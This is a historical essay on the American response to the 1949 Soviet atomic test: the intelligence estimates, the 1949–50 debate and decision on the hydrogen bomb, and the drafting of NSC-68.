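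The decision to announce the test seems to have had two causes. Burr (2019) writes in *National Security Archive Publishes New Documents on the First Soviet Nuclear Test* that the White House wanted to speak before Moscow could celebrate in public. Northrup and Rock trace the timing to a meeting on 23 September, where officials were settling the text and some wanted a few more days for chemical analysis. Stephen Early, who was running the meeting, then took a telephone call and told the others that a rumour of the test would be on the streets within an hour.

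In his *Statement by President Truman in Response to First Soviet Nuclear Test* (1949), Truman referred to "an atomic explosion" in the Soviet Union and avoided the word "bomb". He recalled declaring with the British and Canadian prime ministers in 1945 that no nation could keep a monopoly, and he said that the government had always taken this development into account. Secretary of State Dean Acheson added the same day that the event did not change American policy. They were right that Washington had expected the Soviets to build a bomb eventually, but neither man mentioned that the government had not expected one until 1953.

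The Soviet government had wanted to keep the test secret. Burr explains that Moscow feared giving the United States a reason to speed up its own programme and did not know that the Americans could detect a test. Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, points to the danger of an American attack. In November 1947 the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, had hinted that the secret of the bomb was no longer a secret, which might discourage an attack. Once the Soviets had actually tested a bomb, news of it might provoke an attack before they had built a stockpile, so silence was safer. After Truman's statement, the Soviet news agency TASS attributed the explosion to large-scale blasting for construction work and repeated that the Soviet Union had possessed the secret since 1947. Soviet intelligence later learned from its spies in the British Embassy how the Americans had detected the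 test.

### Congress, the press and the allies

The news came at a bad time for the Truman administration, since Mao Zedong proclaimed the People's Republic of China on 1 October. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine founded by former bomb scientists, moved the hands of its symbolic clock from seven minutes to midnight to three. Congress had been considering a bill to arm the new North Atlantic allies since the summer, and passed it on 28 September. Acheson had named the bill in his statement as part of existing policy. Britain, which had helped detect the test, was in talks with the United States and Canada about closer atomic cooperation when the news broke.

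The members of the congressional atomic committee were less calm by 17 October, when Hillenkoetter defended the CIA's forecasts before them. Millikin said that the country had lacked an adequate intelligence organisation and that nothing he had heard assured him it would have one in future. Senator Edwin Johnson of Colorado asked how the Soviets could "stumble on to the very best way to do this job" without help. Hillenkoetter credited the skill of Soviet scientists. A better explanation emerged in February 1950, when British police arrested Klaus Fuchs, a physicist on the wartime bomb project who had spied for the Soviets.

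A few weeks later Johnson himself gave away one of the most closely guarded secrets of the affair when he mentioned in a television interview that the Soviet bomb contained plutonium. This revealed that the United States had collected debris and could analyse it, and Truman reprimanded him. Sumner Pike, an AEC commissioner, had let slip the same fact in front of reporters at a scientists' banquet on 28 October, but nobody printed it.

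The failed forecast also helped lead the CIA to break up its main analytical office in late 1950. Steury finds that critics cited this error more prominently than any other failing. The office had also failed to foresee the outbreak of the Korean War.

### More bombs, a plan older than the test

On 19 October 1949 Truman approved a large expansion in the production of atomic weapons and fissile material (uranium-235 and plutonium). The proposal was already moving through the government when the Soviet test took place, although the date of the approval makes it look like a response.

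In late July 1949, Truman wrote in *President Truman to the Executive Secretary of the National Security Council (Souers)* that on 8 April he had approved a production level jointly recommended by the AEC and the armed services. He knew then that the Joint Chiefs were studying higher requirements and faster schedules. He had since learned that the services would soon ask for a very substantial increase, and he wanted a review by the AEC and the State and Defense departments. According to Arneson's *Tripartite Negotiations Chronology*, Acheson called in his advisers on 2 August, about four weeks before the Soviet explosion, to discuss the letter and chose who would represent the State Department.

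The Soviet test probably made the request for more bombs easier to approve. By the time the review committee reported on 10 October, arguing against the request had become much harder, and Truman approved the committee's recommendation nine days later. He might have agreed without the test, since the military's reasons for wanting more bombs, such as the Harmon report's call to deliver as many as possible, did not depend on the Soviet Union having one. The test cannot have prompted the request, so the expansion is weak evidence of panic.

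The General Advisory Committee (GAC), the panel under Oppenheimer that advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), was not satisfied that the existing scale of production was "either the maximum or the optimum". In its report of 30 October, part of the AEC's *General Advisory Committee's Majority and Minority Reports on Building the H-Bomb* (1949), it asked for an analysis of unused capacity and suggested doing more with low-grade ore.

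### The new estimates of Soviet strength

Within weeks of the test, American intelligence officers were describing a Soviet atomic force that did not yet exist.

Air Force intelligence reported on 5 and 6 October on Soviet capabilities against the United States and Britain. It judged that the Soviets could use the Tu-4, their copy of the B-29, to drop atomic bombs on the north-western United States and return. Targets further east would require one-way flights until the Soviets learned to refuel in the air. The Tu-4 was real, but the Soviet Union had no atomic bombs at the time because it had used its only plutonium core in the test. Even in June 1950, by Dingman's account, Soviet bombers could fly only one-way missions.

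Other agencies were estimating the number of Soviet bombs. The most important figures appear in the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, the April 1950 report by State and Defense officials that called for a large American and allied military build-up. These figures came from the CIA, with the agreement of the State Department, the armed services and the AEC. The modern count cited most often, by Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, is also an estimate.

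| Year | Soviet bombs projected in NSC-68 (at mid-year) | Norris and Kristensen's count |
|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 10–20 | 5 |
| 1951 | 25–45 | 25 |
| 1952 | 45–90 | 50 |
| 1953 | 70–135 | 120 |
| 1954 | 200 | 150 |

The projection for 1950 was two to four times too high. Soviet records of plutonium production support the lower modern count. The material for the second and third bombs was ready in November and December 1949, about eight weeks apart. At that rate the Soviet Union would have had about five bombs by mid-1950, not counting the one it had exploded. The projections for 1951 to 1953 were more accurate. The modern count is within the projected range each year, though near the bottom at first. The projection for 1954 was a third too high.

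The number of Soviet bombs, however, is a poor guide to how many the Soviet air force could have dropped. Burr, drawing on the historian Steven Zaloga, estimates that the Soviets had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951 and began producing them in quantity in 1953. According to Lobner, the Soviets did not test again until September and October 1951. *Invention & Technology* reports that they used those two tests to choose the design of their first production bomb, which reached the armed forces in 1953. NSC-68 projected 45 to 90 Soviet bombs for mid-1952, but most of those that existed then were probably not ready for use.

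The analysts' numbers were high partly because they were estimating what known or suspected plants could produce. NSC-68 warned that undiscovered plants would make the true total higher. The analysts had also just been attacked in Congress for guessing too low. The ranges were a reasonable guide to the mid-1950s, but they would have badly misled anyone who took them as a description of Soviet power in 1950.

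The CIA's own long paper, dated 6 April 1950, covered not only numbers but also how the bomb would affect Soviet intentions and the risk of war. A shorter version followed on 9 June. Since 1946 the agency had fairly consistently judged that Soviet moves, however threatening, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West. On 25 June, North Korea invaded the South with Stalin's approval. Burr argues that the bomb had emboldened Stalin to back the plan, and cites the Russian scholar Evgueni Bajanov, who found that Stalin had become more confident of the Communist bloc's strength. The Communist victory in China had also raised his confidence, so it is hard to say how much the bomb contributed.

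## The decision to build the hydrogen bomb, October 1949–March 1950

The extra production that Truman approved on 19 October 1949 would provide more bombs of the existing kind. By then several scientists, a member of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and a senator were pressing for a far more powerful weapon. Officials called it the Super, and it later became known as the hydrogen bomb. It would draw most of its energy from nuclear fusion. On 31 January 1950 Truman told the AEC to go ahead, although his scientific advisers had opposed a crash programme and nobody knew whether the bomb would work.

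### How the Super would work

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, whereas fission splits heavy ones. The fuel for the Super was deuterium, a form of hydrogen with a neutron as well as a proton in its nucleus. It makes up about one part in 5,000 of ordinary hydrogen, and industry can separate it fairly cheaply. When two deuterium nuclei fuse, they form either helium and a neutron or a proton and tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen heavier than deuterium. Nuclei repel each other because they all carry a positive charge, so they fuse only when they collide at great speed. This required heating the deuterium to hundreds of millions of degrees, and the only practical way to approach such a temperature was to explode an atomic bomb.

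The attraction of the Super was its size. The designer of an atomic bomb has to keep the material below the critical mass until the moment of firing, which limits how much it can contain. Deuterium has no critical mass, so the builders could make the explosion bigger by adding more of it. They expected 100 to 1,000 times the energy of an atomic bomb. Damage grows more slowly than energy, because a blast spreads in three dimensions while a city lies flat. If E is the energy released,

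radius of destruction ∝ E^(1/3) and area destroyed ∝ E^(2/3).

A bomb with 1,000 times the energy of another would cause comparable blast damage ten times as far away and over 100 times the area. With 100 times the energy, the area would be about 22 times as large. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *The Hydrogen Bomb and International Control* (1950), a booklet for members of Congress, gives the example of Hiroshima, where comparable blast damage might have extended ten miles from the centre instead of one.

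The GAC described the 1949 design in the report that the Atomic Energy Commission has since released. The main fuel would be a cylinder of liquid deuterium. The fission bomb that supplied the heat would probably not ignite deuterium directly, so the designers planned to add some tritium, because a mixture of deuterium and tritium burns at a much lower temperature. The burning mixture would then ignite the rest of the deuterium. The designers hoped that fusion would spread along the cylinder before the explosion scattered the fuel.

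Nobody could show that the hydrogen bomb would work. *In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein 1989), a history of the scientists' part in the decision, traces the main doubt to February 1944, when physicists at Los Alamos realised that fast electrons in the burning fuel would pass their energy to particles of light, which would carry it away. If the fuel lost heat faster than fusion replaced it, the burning would stop. To work out whether this would happen, the physicists had to calculate the fuel's temperature, pressure and motion together, and they were still waiting for computers fast enough to do it. Small experiments could not settle the question, because only an exploding atomic bomb produced the right conditions. The GAC thought the laboratory might need many full tests to find a design that worked, or to be sure that none would.

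The other difficulty was tritium, which reactors make by bombarding lithium with neutrons. Each neutron that makes an atom of tritium could have made an atom of plutonium instead, and a plutonium atom weighs about eighty times as much. Making a kilogram of tritium therefore meant giving up about 80 kilograms of plutonium, enough for some thirteen Nagasaki-type bombs. Half of any stock of tritium also decays in about twelve years. The amount of plutonium given up for the Super depended on how much tritium it needed, and nobody knew that either.

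Before the Soviet test, few people thought the hydrogen bomb, or "Super", was urgent. A conference at Los Alamos in April 1946 had concluded that it could probably be built, but between 1947 and 1949 only three senior physicists worked on it, for about eleven months in total. One of them was Edward Teller, a Hungarian-born theorist who had pursued the idea since 1942. On 23 August 1949, six days before the Soviet explosion, Teller put the Super last on his list of subjects for a meeting on the weapons programme.

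### The campaign for a crash programme

On 5 October, less than two weeks after Truman announced the Soviet test, Lewis Strauss asked his fellow AEC commissioners for a "quantum jump", an effort comparable, if necessary, to the one that had produced the first atomic bomb. He wrote that this was "the way to stay ahead". He also gave his memorandum to Senator McMahon and to the executive secretary of the National Security Council, who passed it to Truman.

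Ernest Lawrence, the Nobel laureate who ran the Radiation Laboratory at Berkeley, had paid little attention to the Super until then. He and his colleague Luis Alvarez went to Los Alamos on 7 October, where Teller and others thought the project had a good chance of success if there was plenty of tritium. Three days later they told McMahon that the Soviet Union was giving the Super top priority and might be ahead. They said that, for the first time, they feared the United States could lose a war.

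They had two grounds for this, and neither was evidence of a Soviet project. They pointed out that Peter Kapitza, a leading Soviet physicist, was an authority on light elements, but Kapitza had quarrelled with Beria and lost his institute in 1946. They also reasoned that the Soviet Union could not compete with American production of atomic bombs, so it had every incentive to be first with the Super. But a country short of plutonium had the most to lose by using its neutrons to make tritium instead, and it would need atomic bombs to set off the Super in any case.

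The failed forecast made such guesses hard to resist. On 13 October John Manley, the associate director of Los Alamos, told the staff that the laboratory had planned on a Soviet bomb in 1952 and should now go as fast as its resources allowed, without assuming any timetable for Soviet work. The same day, Teller circulated a letter warning that if the Soviets demonstrated a Super first, "our situation will be hopeless". By 17 October McMahon was telling the AEC that there was reason to fear a Soviet crash programme and that the American effort should be as urgent as the wartime project.

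### The report of 30 October

The AEC asked the GAC whether it should pursue the Super as a high priority. It also asked whether the United States would use such a bomb if it had one, and whether one would be worth two, five or fifty existing bombs. Eight of the GAC's nine members met in Washington on 28–30 October.

The members arrived with differing views. James Conant, the president of Harvard, had already told Oppenheimer that the Super would be built "over my dead body". Oppenheimer had written on 21 October that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon, though he dreaded the country adopting it as the way to keep the peace. Lilienthal's diary for the Saturday records Conant as flatly opposed on moral grounds, while the physicists Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi were inclined to go ahead. By Sunday Fermi and Rabi had changed their minds. Several participants later credited Conant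 with persuading the others. The ninth member, the chemist Glenn Seaborg, was in Europe and had written beforehand that he deplored the prospect of a huge effort on the Super but could not conclude that the country should refrain.

The military witnesses gave the committee little reason to think the bomb was essential. General Omar Bradley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, said its main value would be psychological.

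All eight members agreed that an all-out effort would be wrong "at the present moment", and all hoped that the weapon could be avoided altogether. They judged that an imaginative and concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a Super within five years. They objected that the bomb was too powerful to aim at military or industrial targets alone, so it carried "the policy of exterminating civilian populations" much further than the atomic bomb had. They also doubted that it would destroy more area per dollar than fission bombs, given what aircraft could carry, and thought a smaller version would have no economic advantage.

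They proposed a substantial alternative, with more fissile material, faster work on atomic bombs for battlefield use, and new reactors to supply neutrons for several purposes. One purpose was to make boosters, which are fission bombs containing a little deuterium and tritium. The fusion of these adds neutrons, which make the fission more complete. The majority asked the AEC to make clear to its contractors that the new reactors were not a step towards the Super. That distinction would have been difficult to maintain, since the reactors could make tritium for either weapon.

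Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, signed a majority annex recommending that the United States never build the bomb. They argued that its existence would turn world opinion against the country and that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They doubted that the Soviets would have one within ten years and did not think an American programme would deter them from trying. If the Soviets did use one, the large American stock of atomic bombs would be "comparably effective" in reprisal. They thought that by giving up the Super, the United States could set an example and put some limit on total war.

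Fermi and Rabi wrote a separate annex in stronger moral language, calling the Super "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but made their renunciation conditional. They wanted Truman to tell the world that starting such a programme was wrong and to invite other nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. They thought a pledge would be worth having even without inspectors, because the United States could probably detect a test, as the Air Force had shown eight weeks earlier. If another country broke its pledge, they argued, the American stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation.

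The two annexes conflict on how the United States could respond to a Soviet Super. The majority thought that the United States could do without the weapon even if the Soviets built it. Fermi and Rabi implied that a Soviet programme would release the United States from its promise. But they also said that atomic bombs were an adequate answer, which leaves unclear why the United States would then need the Super. Galison and Bernstein make this criticism and add that the members, who had supported slow research since early 1947, never explained why they now wanted to stop it. The most likely reason is that a request for a crash programme forced them to decide about a weapon they had been able to treat as remote.

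### A divided government

The five AEC commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal sent Truman their views on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). He, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth recommended against developing the weapon "at this time" and wanted Truman to say so publicly. Gordon Dean and Strauss wanted to approach Moscow first through secret diplomatic channels about controlling weapons of mass destruction. If that failed, and the Defense Department agreed, they wanted the United States to build the bomb and announce it.

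The commissioners disagreed even though they accepted the same facts. All five thought that the Super had a better-than-even chance of working, that it would take at least three years, and that the Soviets could probably build one in about the same time. They also agreed that by 1956 it might not greatly increase the area of the Soviet Union that American bombs could destroy. Smyth argued that a decision not to build would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed. Dean feared that a public renunciation could give Moscow a monopoly and would shake Western Europe's confidence.

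The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told the Secretary of Defense on 23 November that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the hydrogen bomb when the United States did not, and that it was imperative to find out whether a thermonuclear explosion was feasible. On 13 January 1950 they gave a longer answer to the GAC, estimating that finding out whether it was feasible would cost $100–200 million. They said they did not want to destroy large cities for their own sake, and that the immorality lay in starting a war, whatever weapons were used. Truman thought their paper "made a lot of sense".

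Senator Edwin Johnson had also mentioned the Super in his indiscreet television interview, and on 18 November the *Washington Post* put the story on its front page. Truman then tried to keep the argument private by forbidding government employees and scientific advisers to speak about it in public. The order silenced the GAC, but senators and scientists outside the government went on campaigning for the bomb.

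He also asked three men to advise him: Acheson, Lilienthal and Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense. Lilienthal opposed the Super and Johnson wanted it, so Acheson had the deciding voice. The committee met on 22 December and then not again for more than a month, partly because Acheson and Johnson distrusted each other. Outside the committee, Acheson consulted Oppenheimer, whose case did not persuade him. He also asked for advice from George Kennan, the diplomat who had devised the containment policy, and from Paul Nitze, who was replacing Kennan as head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff.

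Kennan finished a long paper on the international control of atomic energy on 20 January. He thought the government had to decide what atomic weapons were for before it could decide about the Super. If it wanted them only to deter an atomic attack or to retaliate, it needed a small number and could promise never to use them first. If it counted on them to win a war, as its war plans did, it could not sincerely offer to give them up. Kennan preferred the more limited purpose. He also wanted to try again for an agreement with Moscow. He was ready to accept weaker safeguards than Baruch had proposed because he thought an unrestrained arms race was more dangerous.

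Kennan's argument was consistent, but it depended on a cheaper way of defending Western Europe than anyone had found. Under a promise not to use the bomb first, the few Western divisions would have had to face the Soviet army without nuclear weapons. Kennan accepted this because he did not expect the Soviet army to attack. Nitze was less confident and wanted both stronger conventional forces and the hydrogen bomb.

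### Could the United States hold back?

Strauss tried to settle the matter by putting three written questions to Smyth. Smyth answered yes when asked whether the Soviets could build a Super and whether they might try. Asked whether the United States could do without one, he wrote, "I don't know". That reply was reasonable, because the likelihood of a Soviet bomb did not by itself establish that the United States needed one too.

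Strauss was right about Soviet intentions. A group of theorists under Igor Tamm had been working on thermonuclear weapons since 1948, and one of them, Andrei Sakharov, had already proposed a design. Oppenheimer was too hopeful when he told Alvarez over lunch on 29 October that the Soviets would not build a hydrogen bomb if the United States did not. How quickly they would have moved without an American programme is less certain, since the Soviet government ordered the bomb's development on 26 February 1950, four weeks after Truman's announcement.

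The argument that American restraint would set an example was also weak. According to an associate, Acheson asked how anyone could persuade "a paranoid adversary" to disarm by example. McMahon compared the idea to appeasement. The GAC made the example less convincing by proposing to give up the Super while building more atomic bombs, battlefield weapons and boosters. A Soviet planner would have seen a rapidly growing American arsenal and a promise not to build a weapon that did not yet exist.

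The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed relied on detection and retaliation, so it avoids Acheson's objection that an example would not move Moscow. Its weakness was that the United States would detect a violation only when the Soviets tested a bomb, by which point it might be three years or more behind. How much that mattered depended on whether being second would be dangerous. The Dean and Strauss plan to approach Moscow in secret would have required even less of the United States, but Truman did not try that either.

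The advocates thought that being second would be disastrous. Herbert York, a physicist who later ran the second American weapons laboratory, wrote in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that they believed renouncing the Super would at best make the United States a second-class power and at worst amount to surrender. The chemist Harold Urey predicted that a Soviet Union with the only hydrogen bombs would issue an ultimatum. But Lee DuBridge, a GAC member and president of the California Institute of Technology, pointed out to Lilienthal in December that the threat of the atomic bomb had not made the Soviets give way to American demands. A Soviet leader who issued an ultimatum would also have faced several hundred American atomic bombs.

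DuBridge also estimated the Super's military advantage. It might devastate 100 times the area that an atomic bomb could, but no realistic target was that large, and about thirty atomic bombs could do the same job. The Super would use as much fissile material as four atomic bombs, and producing its tritium would take up reactor time that could have produced four more. It would therefore do the work of thirty atomic bombs with the resources of eight, an advantage of nearly four to one, which he reduced to two or three to one to allow for the extra time and effort.

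His estimate of what a Super would require was a guess, because the amount of tritium needed was unknown. He was less persuasive on delivery. He conceded that one Super would be easier to deliver than thirty atomic bombs, but thought that both attacks would need about the same escort. The Air Force knew little about its targets, so a weapon that could miss by miles and needed only one aircraft to get through had obvious value, provided an aircraft could carry it. Oppenheimer had joked that the Super might have to travel by ox cart. Delivery by ship would suit the Soviet Union better than the United States, because more of the important American cities were ports.

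Robert LeBaron, who headed the committee linking the AEC and the armed services, admitted to Manley in November that the military analysts had not thought deeply about how they would use a hydrogen bomb or what it would add to fission bombs. When the Joint Chiefs called a Soviet monopoly "intolerable", they were mostly judging how Americans and their allies would react. That judgement was probably sound, and it weighed heavily with a president whose opponents were already accusing his administration of losing China. But it did not show that the United States would be unable to deter a Soviet attack.

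McMahon had the stronger moral argument, at least against the majority annex. He asked how burning 1,000 square miles with one Super differed from destroying the same area with 143 fission bombs. American war plans already called for atomic attacks on Soviet cities, and the GAC wanted more bombs. DuBridge replied that if the country's moral position was already bad, it should try to improve it. He did not claim that the atomic bomb was moral and the Super immoral.

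### What Truman ordered on 31 January

By late January the opposition was shrinking. Smyth hinted to McMahon's committee on 27 January that he might now support the Super, and Pike said he did not know what his own views were. On 31 January Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal agreed on a recommendation, Lilienthal reluctantly, and took it to Truman at the White House. The meeting lasted seven minutes. Gordon Arneson, the State Department's adviser on atomic energy, later recalled that Truman asked whether the Russians could do it and, when told they could, said there was no choice.

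In a letter to Lilienthal, Truman (1950) directed the AEC to determine whether a thermonuclear weapon was technically feasible. The AEC and the Defense Department were to decide together on the scale and pace of the effort. According to *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons Program*, a later memorandum by Foster, the acting Secretary of Defense, Truman also ordered work on the means of delivery to proceed at the same time. He forbade the release of any further official information about the project without his approval. He separately asked for a review of American aims and strategy, which became NSC-68.

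The order did not cover production. Acheson had wanted the committee to say explicitly that Truman was deferring any decision to manufacture hydrogen bombs, but Johnson objected and Acheson gave way. In his public announcement, *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), Truman said that he had directed the AEC to "continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. Lilienthal had suggested the word "continue", which made the new priority sound like existing policy. Many members of the House of Representatives cheered the announcement. In a Gallup poll taken that week, 73 per cent of Americans supported developing the bomb and 18 per cent opposed it, although nearly half wanted to seek an agreement with the Soviets first.

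Warner Schilling, a political scientist who interviewed Oppenheimer and others involved, argued in *The H-Bomb Decision* (1961) that Truman had chosen the course that closed off the fewest alternatives. His advisers disagreed about strategy, diplomacy and morality, and a programme to test feasibility let him avoid settling most of these disputes. McMahon and Strauss got work on the bomb, and Acheson and Lilienthal got a review. Truman could still decline to produce the weapon if a test succeeded. Schilling thought that, as a result, the government never properly faced the questions the GAC and Kennan had raised about how far to rely on nuclear weapons.

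The wording of the order supports Schilling's account. NSC-68 quotes the recommendation that Truman accepted. The recommendation's drafters asked whether a feasibility programme would prejudge the "more fundamental decisions" about stockpiling and using the weapon, and conceded that a successful test would greatly increase the pressure to produce it. But the order did close one option, a public promise not to develop the Super, whether absolute or conditional, because the United States could make that promise only before it began. Schilling's account is therefore more accurate about how Truman avoided an argument among his advisers than about the choices he left open.

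### Fuchs and the order of 10 March

On 1 February Truman learned that Klaus Fuchs had confessed. York later claimed that Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal had known about Fuchs when they met on 31 January, but Galison and Bernstein found no contemporary evidence for this and much against it. The case gave the bomb's advocates a new reason for haste, but it did not cause the January decision.

Fuchs had attended the April 1946 conference on the Super at Los Alamos, and some newspapers reported that he had given away the secret of the hydrogen bomb. Senator Millard Tydings, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, said that Fuchs might save the Soviets a year or more. Oppenheimer disagreed, telling State and Defense officials on 27 February that the Soviets would be "marvelous indeed" if they had made any progress with what Fuchs could have told them. He was probably right, because the 1946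 design was the same cylinder that the Americans could not make work. Soviet physicists studied a similar one for several years before giving it up.

Truman accepted the more alarming view. On 10 March he secretly ordered the AEC to prepare to produce hydrogen bombs without waiting to learn whether one was possible. Galison and Bernstein conclude that this virtually committed the country to mass production if the bomb worked. They attribute the order partly to Fuchs and partly to a pessimistic new study of atomic bombing, which reached the Joint Chiefs on 10 February. The study examined whether the bombers would get through, which the Harmon committee had not done, and its findings made a weapon that needed fewer aircraft more attractive.

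When the order came, the scientists had no weapon ready to produce. Seventeen days later Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, cabled the AEC that he needed "scientific rather than engineering assistance" and could not recruit enough theorists. Hans Bethe, who had led the wartime theory group there, had refused in February to work on the bomb because he thought it morally wrong and bad for national security. In August the laboratory reported in *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) that it still could not say whether any thermonuclear weapon was feasible.

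## NSC-68 and the rearmament programme, 1950

On 31 January 1950, Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb and told Acheson and Louis Johnson to re-examine American aims in peace and war and the plans for achieving them. They were to take into account that the Soviet Union probably had fission bombs and might build a hydrogen bomb. Their report, finished on 7 April, became known as NSC-68. It called for the United States and its allies to rearm on a scale that the drafters privately expected to triple the American military budget. Truman did not approve its conclusions until 30 September, three months after war broke out in Korea.

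### Who wrote it, and for whom

The National Security Council had only a small staff in 1950, so Nitze's Policy Planning Staff in the State Department did the work. Nitze was a former Wall Street banker who had helped run the official survey of what American bombing had achieved in the war. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, his survey work on Japan convinced him that American weakness had provoked the attack on Pearl Harbor.

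Nitze had largely made up his mind before the drafting began. After seeing Acheson on 2 February, he told his staff that there were growing signs of toughness in Moscow, though his biographer finds it unclear what they were. Six days later he circulated a study in which he argued that Soviet leaders had become more willing to take risks, including using force in local areas, and that this might set off a general war by accident. He did not think they were plotting a surprise attack, but he expected them to test American resolve in places such as Berlin, Indochina and Korea.

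The drafting group included officers and officials from the Defense Department, but Johnson distrusted the exercise. He had promised Truman to hold the military budget to $13 billion and suspected Acheson and the armed services of conspiring to break that limit. He ordered that all contact between the services and the State Department go through his own office. In a 1993 lecture at the National War College, Nitze recalled that the senior officers had so fully accepted Johnson's limit that they asked only for a few more air groups, a couple of divisions and some ships, and could not imagine an increase of more than $5 billion. It took long discussions to persuade General Truman Landon, who represented the Joint Chiefs, that the group was reconsidering the whole of American strategy.

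On 22 March Acheson and Johnson met in Nitze's conference room to hear the draft. Johnson said he had learned of it only that morning, refused to listen to its conclusions and stormed out. Nitze had meanwhile won over the services one by one. By the time the report reached Johnson for signature, Acheson, the three service secretaries and all the Joint Chiefs had endorsed it, and he signed too.

Acheson wrote in his memoirs that the purpose of NSC-68 was to "bludgeon the mass mind of 'top government'" so that the president could make a decision and officials would carry it out. Nitze disputed this in 1993, saying that the drafters had wanted to give Truman a thorough secret assessment and had left public information for later. The records support Acheson. *Forging the Strategy of Containment* (1994), S. Nelson Drew's collection of the main documents, quotes Nitze telling the drafters on 10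 March that they needed "a gospel which lends itself to preaching". They also planned to have prominent citizens restate their conclusions for the public in what they called "Hemingway sentences". According to his biographer, Nitze said in 1953 that only one per cent of the information in NSC-68 was really secret, but the government kept it classified until 1975.

The drafters may have believed what they wrote, but they chose their language to persuade, so the sweeping passages about freedom and slavery are not a neutral estimate of Soviet policy.

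### The argument for 1954

NSC-68 argued that Soviet leaders wanted above all to keep absolute power at home and in the countries they already controlled. According to the report, they believed this required them to extend their authority further and remove any effective opposition, so they were seeking to dominate Europe and Asia. The report held that the United States was the main obstacle to this and therefore the main enemy. It treated Soviet hostility as built into the system, because the mere existence of free societies threatened a government that ruled by force.

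NSC-68 reported the Joint Chiefs' view that, in a war in 1950, the Soviet army could overrun most of Western Europe and drive towards the oilfields of the Middle East. They also believed that Soviet aircraft could attack Britain and drop atomic bombs on selected targets in North America. The claim about atomic attacks overestimated the size and usability of the Soviet stockpile.

NSC-68 took 1954 as the year of greatest danger because the CIA projected that the Soviet Union would have 200 atomic bombs by the middle of that year. For planning purposes, the paper assumed that 40 to 60 per cent would hit their targets. That meant about 100 bombs on the United States, which it judged would do serious damage. The calculation assumed that the Soviet Union would achieve surprise and that the United States would build no better defences than it had already planned. It also assumed that Soviet aircraft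 could reach American cities, and NSC-68 judged that the Soviet Union already had more than enough bombers for its bombs.

Nitze later complained that people had misread 1954 as a forecast of war. He said the group had never believed that Moscow had a timetable for attack, and that 1954 was when the Soviet Union could do enough damage to deter the United States from using atomic weapons first. NSC-68 did make that point in 1950, but it also warned that once the Soviet leaders calculated that a surprise attack could wipe out the American advantage, they "might be tempted to strike swiftly and with stealth". Two large atomic forces might therefore make war more likely instead of deterring it.

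### Why more atomic bombs would not be enough

NSC-68 argued that the Soviet bomb would gradually make it impossible for the West to rely on atomic weapons in place of army divisions. It shared the Harmon committee's doubt that an atomic attack would force a Soviet surrender or save Western Europe, but argued that one could weaken Soviet industry enough for the United States to win a long war.

Even this limited benefit would shrink as the Soviet stockpile grew. Soviet bombs could destroy the overseas airfields that American bombers had to use, and Britain might soon be too exposed to serve as a base. Each side would gain greatly from striking first, and a secretive police state was better placed than a democracy to prepare a surprise attack. More American bombs would make retaliation more certain but would not remove the advantage of surprise.

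NSC-68 also considered smaller conflicts. If Soviet or allied forces seized a limited area, the United States had too few troops to resist. It could accept the loss or threaten a world war, and the threat would become less believable once a world war meant atomic bombs on American cities. NSC-68 warned that allies who saw this would drift into neutrality. This was its most convincing argument for conventional forces, because it held even if Moscow did not want a world war, as long as Soviet leaders and West European governments noticed that the American threat had become more dangerous to carry out.

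The same reasoning led Nitze and his colleagues to reject a promise never to use atomic weapons first, which Kennan had favoured in January. Nitze had suggested to Acheson on 17 January that the review start with a presumption in favour of using atomic weapons only in retaliation. By April he and his colleagues had concluded that such a promise would be insincere while the West could not defend itself without the bomb. They thought Moscow would read it as an admission of weakness and the allies would take it as a sign that the United States meant to abandon them. The policy would have to wait until the United States had enough conventional forces.

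NSC-68 devoted only a few lines to stockpiling hydrogen bombs, a question the January decision had left open. It said that the United States should produce and stockpile the weapon if it proved feasible and added significantly to American strength, and that too little was known to judge how to use it in war. Truman had already issued a secret order on 10 March to prepare for production.

### The four courses

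The drafters compared four courses of action.

- **Continuing current policies** would leave American and allied strength declining relative to Soviet strength. They expected the allies to lose confidence and the United States to withdraw from one position after another.
- **Isolation** would bring commitments into line with forces by giving up the commitments. The Soviet Union could then dominate Europe and Asia and turn their resources against an isolated United States.
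- **War** in the near future would probably not produce a quick Soviet surrender, and many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant.
- **A rapid build-up** of military, economic and political strength would deter attack, reassure the allies and, over time, push the Soviet Union into retreat and internal change.

The build-up won easily because NSC-68 described the other three courses as routes to defeat or disaster. It did not analyse a moderate increase of the kind the Joint Chiefs had first wanted, though it remarked in general terms that "half-measures will be more costly and more dangerous". It also did not consider giving up some commitments while strengthening others. It treated isolation as the eventual result of current policies, so any course short of a full build-up seemed to lead there.

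NSC-68 did not count negotiation as a course of action. It held that a general settlement was impossible until the balance of strength had shifted and the Soviet system had begun to change. Until then, offers to negotiate would be mainly a tactic for winning public support and reducing the immediate risk of war. It said that if Moscow accepted effective control of both atomic and conventional weapons without changing its other policies, Washington would have to think carefully about whether to agree, but it considered such an acceptance unlikely. This position differed sharply from Kennan's advice in January.

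Besides new divisions and aircraft, NSC-68 recommended more military aid for allies, civil defence, better intelligence, higher taxes and cuts in other federal spending. It also recommended covert support for unrest and revolt in selected Soviet satellite states. It said the government should stress in public that the build-up was defensive, which would have been hard to reconcile with covertly supporting revolt.

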